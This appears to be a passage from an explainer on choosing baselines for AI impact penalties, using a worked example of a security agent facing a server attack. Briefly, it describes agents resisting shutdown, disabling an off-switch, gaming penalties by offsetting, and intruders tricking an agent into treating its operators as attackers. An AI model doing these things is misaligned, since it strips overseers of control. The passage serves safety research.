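How well the reset works depends on what the company pays for:

| The company pays for | Agent's behaviour | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The eviction | Evicts at the first step, then idles | 1 |
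| Every block | Blocks for ten steps | 10 |
| The first block only | Blocks for ten steps | 46 |
| The first block only | Blocks once, then idles | 1 |

After an eviction that earns a reward, the no-ops start again from a network without an attacker, so nothing further counts as a deviation. If every block earns a reward, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline. If only the first block earns one, the agent still avoids a penalty of $45\lambda$ by letting the rest of the attack through.

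Krakovna adds that the reset baseline still needs inaction rollouts at each reset and at the end of the episode, or it will miss delayed effects. With a horizon of nine, these rollouts again give the eviction a penalty of 10. On AXRP, she said this whole approach felt "a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer to which baseline is right.

Lindner and colleagues sketch another way to separate good offsetting from bad. If the designer has a causal graph of the environment, they can use it to identify the task's consequences, defined as whatever the goal state causes. The agent must leave those alone but may undo everything else. After an eviction, the servers' survival would be a protected consequence, but a port the agent opened during the response would not be, so the agent could close it. This approach works only for tasks with a goal state.

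The 2020 paper's own method doesn't penalise a rescue for making more tasks possible. It imagines an unknown future task and two agents attempting it, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit only if both succeed. In a deterministic world, the credit for task $i$ is

$$\min\big(V_i(s_t),\; V_i(s'_t)\big),$$

where $V_i$ is how well an agent could do at that task. A task that needs a server the attacker would have taken is worth 0 in the baseline, so the credit is 0 whether or not the agent saves the server. In such a world, the method gives the same incentives as decrease-only relative reachability, so it can still discourage an eviction.

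### Defaults that defend

A block is a crude default because it fits only one kind of attack. Krakovna and colleagues suggested the road-following policy, and the equivalent for a security agent would be an ordinary response to intrusions.

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a default policy instead of writing one. This "dumber" policy would represent what should normally happen. The stepwise baseline would use it at each state, and AUP would then amount to improving on that policy.

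Suppose the trained default blocks each step of the attack with probability $p$. It then loses $1-p$ servers per step on average. Over ten steps, the expected penalties are

$$10(1-p) \text{ for blocking} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10p \text{ for idling.}$$

If the default policy blocks with probability $p$, then $p = 0$ gives the stepwise inaction baseline and $p = 1$ gives the block default. The penalty favours defence only if $p > 1/2$. A policy trained only on a quiet network would probably never have learned to block, so $p$ would be close to 0 when an attack came.

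Even when the default policy defends, an agent can be penalised for defending better. If the attacker tries to take three servers per step from an initial ten and the default saves one of them, the baseline has eight servers after the first step. An agent that saves all three incurs a penalty of 2, while an agent that saves none incurs a penalty of only 1, despite the worse outcome.

Human behaviour could also supply the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand over to a human at any step. Kosoy judges performance against the expected performance of an agent that always hands over. A designer could adapt this idea for an impact penalty.

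Suppose the human operator needs three steps to notice the attack and then evicts the attacker. If the baseline hands over to the human from the start, it has 9, 8 and 7 servers after the first three steps and 7 from then on. An agent that blocks throughout incurs a penalty of $1 + 2 + 3 + 7 \times 3 = 27$. An agent that idles throughout matches the baseline for three steps and then falls behind by one more server at each step, so it incurs $1 + 2 + \dots + 7 = 28$. The penalty is therefore nearly the same for an agent that stops the attack sooner than the human would and one that never stops it. An agent that copied the human's three-step delay would incur no penalty.

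Shah's standard, what people expect the agent to do, works better here because blocking incurs a penalty of 0 if the owner expects the agent to block at once. But if the owner expects the agent to fail, the baseline would include many lost servers, and a successful defence would count as a large impact. Shah also said he saw no clear way to implement the standard in code.

A standing defence procedure is easier to implement, since many companies already have written instructions for dealing with an intrusion. The procedure might tell the agent to isolate any machine that raises an alarm and otherwise do nothing. It would leave the technician in peace and make isolation free during an attack. Lindner and colleagues consider such expert-written safe policies for continuous control in general, and warn that writing them takes time and isn't always feasible. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement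 Learning*, the choice appears explicitly in the objective,

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(X_t;\, a, a'),$$

where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome, $X_t$ is the situation and $HR$ is a harm rate measured against the reference action $a'$. If $a'$ is "isolate the machine", an agent that stands by can do harm by comparison. If $a'$ is "do nothing", standing by is the reference itself.

Whoever writes the procedure therefore has to decide before the attack which defences go unpenalised. Suppose the instructions cover an intruder who deletes files, but this one encrypts the backups without raising an alarm. The default is then to do nothing, and an agent that notices the encryption by some other means is penalised for stopping it, as it would be under an inaction baseline. An attacker who has read the procedure would choose a method that it doesn't mention. The default fails against new attacks,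 when a company would most want an agent that can work out its own response.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the penalty weight based on observed losses, but its guarantee requires a safe default action, and an attack can leave the agent without one.

### Rollouts under the agent's own policy

A designer can also keep the no-op as the default and change the policy used in the rollouts. For the jumping robot, Lindner and colleagues suggested following the agent's current policy in the rollout after the action. They consider inaction the logical choice for the baseline, so the two rollouts would follow different policies. Alternatively, both rollouts could follow the agent's policy.

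The table compares the options at the end of a nine-step rollout. In the last column there is no attack, and the agent's policy is to wipe all ten servers as soon as it can.

| Rollout after the action | Rollout from the baseline | Block for ten steps | Evict once | Disconnect, clean, reconnect | Wipe a quiet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops | No-ops | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent's policy | No-ops | 100 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
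| Agent's policy | Agent's policy | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixed version increases the penalty for most defence. An agent that blocks now and plans to keep blocking ends its rollout with ten servers, while the baseline ends with none, so the penalty is 10 for each of the ten blocks. The penalty for disconnecting the whole network, cleaning it and reconnecting it also triples, because at each of the three steps the agent gives up in the baseline and leaves the company with nothing online.

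The mixed version also penalises doing nothing. An agent that pauses for one step and plans to defend afterwards ends with nine servers, while the baseline ends with none, so the pause incurs a penalty of 9. The mixed version does reduce the robot's total penalty from 2 to 1. The robot is no longer penalised for jumping, because the rollout includes the landing, but it is still penalised for landing, because the baseline contains a crash.

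If both rollouts use the agent's policy, the penalty for defence becomes much smaller. An agent that does nothing at this step resumes its defence at the next and loses only one server. An eviction therefore incurs a penalty of 1 instead of 10, and a three-step response incurs 1 in total.

But the default then also includes damage the agent intends to do. If it would wipe the quiet network at the next step anyway, wiping it now doesn't change the end point, and the penalty is 0. A discounted rollout penalises the one-step difference, but only by $10(1-\gamma)$, or 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Similarly, if an agent means to disable its off-switch, the rollout lets it do so at a later step, which an inaction rollout would not.

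The penalty also depends on what the agent has learned so far. If the agent's policy is close to inaction at the start of training, its first eviction incurs a penalty of nearly the full 10. Once it evicts routinely, an eviction incurs a penalty of 1. Suppose the agent receives a reward of $w$ at the end for each intact server, with $w$ between $\lambda/10$ and $\lambda$. In theory, the agent then keeps doing whatever it did at the start, whether that was idling or evicting.

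Krakovna suggested a similar comparison for a different reason. The initial inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start, which complicates standard learning methods. Writing as Vika, she suggested computing a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. In the comments, she described a sampled version: pick a random number $N$, run both policies for $N$ steps and compare the two states. If $N$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, an agent that defends throughout incurs a penalty of 5.5 on average, and one that idles incurs 0. The 5.5 is a tenth of the 55 in the first table because the agent incurs the penalty once instead of ten times. The method requires a model of everything the agent might do, not just of no-ops.

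Naiff and Goel propose a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and the baseline does nothing during them, like an initial inaction baseline that restarts every $\tau$ steps. If the penalty applies at each step and $\tau$ divides ten evenly, ten steps of blocking incur a total penalty of $5(\tau+1)$, and an eviction at the start incurs $\tau(\tau+1)/2$. With a five-step window, the totals are 30 and 15. Any window longer than one step penalises the defender more than a one-step window would. Naiff and Goel accept some offsetting within the window but consider undoing old changes more dangerous, since other people may now rely on them.

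### A baseline without the attacker

Every rollout above that penalises an eviction includes the attacker's future moves. The sixth baseline in the first table leaves them out. It compares the actual world with one where the agent does nothing, the attacker is gone, and everyone else carries on as before. Both worlds have ten servers if the agent blocks or evicts the attacker, but an idle agent falls one server short of the reference at each step.

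The starting-state baseline also gives defence a penalty of 0, but only because it keeps the network fixed in its original state. A baseline that removes only the attacker still includes the technician's work. If he retires one server, that baseline contains nine servers, so the agent has no reason to stop him.

Removing the attacker from the baseline also reverses the odd result that relative reachability penalises an eviction more than a block. In the one-server example, the baseline is now an intact server with no attacker. This is also the state after an eviction, so the penalty for evicting is 0 in both the absolute and the decrease-only version. After a block, the agent can still reach two states that it couldn't reach from the baseline, so the absolute penalty is 2/3. Of the candidates, this baseline most clearly matches what the company wants.

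If the attacker has already planted a program that will encrypt the servers, the baseline simulation has to leave out both him and the program. The designer also has to decide when the removal begins. If the attacker took five servers before the agent arrived, and the baseline removes him from the start, an agent that saves the other five incurs a penalty of 5 at every step for losses it couldn't have prevented. Removing him only from the current step onward avoids this.

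The agent also needs a way to tell an attacker from everyone else. Someone shutting down servers one by one could be an intruder, a technician or a hired security tester. Suppose the agent believes with probability $q$ that he is an attacker. If it stops him, its expected penalty per step is $1-q$, because an honest technician would have retired the server. If it lets him continue, the expected penalty is $q$. Stopping him therefore has the lower expected penalty only when $q$ is above one half, and an intruder can keep $q$ below that by looking like a technician.

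The opposite mistake may be worse. If the agent classifies its operator as an attacker, the baseline leaves out the operator's shutdown command. The agent would then be penalised for accepting the shutdown but not for resisting it. An intruder who can't break into the servers might try to exploit this by convincing the agent that its operators are attackers.

Naiff and Goel would rather the agent err on the side of caution. In their example, an agent restrains someone because it believes he might commit a crime. They think the agent should avoid doing this, because the impact is high while the value is debatable and perhaps only slightly positive. Their advice fits a suspected future crime better than an attack in progress, when servers are already disappearing and there is less doubt about the harm.

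Designers could average over what an attacker might do, which avoids having to name one. Lindner and colleagues take up Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular courses of events. These probabilities average over everything the agent doesn't control. If the attacker takes a server with probability 0.1 per step, an idle agent has the same probabilities as the baseline and incurs no penalty. This solves the problem with random seeds, where differences between two independent simulations penalise the agent for doing nothing. However, blocking the attack raises the probability of an intact server from 0.9 to 1, and the difference of 0.1 still counts as impact because the baseline includes the attack in proportion to its probability.

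### Can the baseline avoid a value judgement?

The attacker-free baseline works because someone has judged whose actions belong in the default. Shah doubted that impact measures could do without such judgements. He said that people want these measures to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent catastrophic outcomes) and useful (so that the AI system can still do useful work), but he thought it hard to have all three together. He said that researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and would eventually have to face the tradeoff with usefulness.

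The ten-server totals fit Shah's doubt fairly well. The starting-state baseline needs no judgement about people and favours saving the servers, but it leads the agent to interfere with the technician. The inaction baselines don't need that judgement either, and under them the agent leaves the technician alone, but they penalise defence. The attacker-free baseline gets both cases right but isn't objective, because it needs a judgement about people. The fit is loose, because Shah was worried about catastrophes the AI system itself causes, not attacks it fails to stop.

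In the comments on Vika's post, Koen Holtman, who has worked on measures of lost options, asked whether tuning a few constants could really make an agent choose as people would want when it must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He was more concerned about other agents, because he thought a drive for power becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two power-seeking parties with different goals meet in the same environment. He therefore wanted models with two or more players.

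Turner replied that he sees two purposes for impact measures: stopping advanced AI systems from seizing power, and preventing side effects such as broken vases. He thinks the second is hopeless without the first if the agent is superhuman. If the first has a clean solution, he expects that it won't need an account of what things in the world mean to people, and that the agent won't have to track other agents' power as long as it doesn't gain much itself. But he agreed that fully solving the second would need such an account, and said he was thinking more about power-seeking among several players.

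Holtman answered that he was more concerned with what the designers have to model than with what the agent does. In his work on keeping AI systems correctable, he had to extend his model to define who controls whom, although the agent's reward function didn't need the extension. Designers might likewise need a measure of several players' power to see whether a penalty works.

The server example supports Holtman on this point. If the agent idles, the attacker gains ten servers and the agent gains nothing, so a penalty on the agent's own power doesn't apply. Only a measure that includes the attacker would show that the attacker had gained power. Turner can accept that result for his first purpose, since an agent that stands by hasn't seized anything. But distinguishing a rescue from vandalism seems to belong to his second purpose, where he agrees that the designer needs to say something about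 values.

Krakovna wanted impact measures to use as little of this information as possible but thought it unlikely that they could manage without any. An agent might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world, without explicit instructions. A security agent, for example, could learn that people repair broken servers and rarely delete their own backups. Holtman doubted that such methods avoid relying on human values. He argued that even a single button that lets the owner express disapproval brings in everything the owner knows about good and bad outcomes.

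Naiff and Goel think that people may at least agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler, they write, would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful while disagreeing about its worth. They suggest a cautious rule for combining opinions, under which an act is impactful if it is impactful to anyone:

$$d_{A,B} = \max(d_A,\, d_B).$$

Under this rule, if the intruder counts as one of the people, evicting him always scores as a large impact because it affects him so much, even if it changes little for the company. To avoid this, the designer has to leave him out of the maximum, which again requires deciding who the attacker is.

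On AXRP, Krakovna suggested that a separate impact term may be worth keeping even if it has to include human preferences, because she expected the resulting reward function to be easier to interpret than one in which an agent had learned all its values together. With an attacker-free baseline, for instance, a company could inspect the rule that determines whose actions the baseline leaves out, and check that it doesn't exclude the company's own operators.
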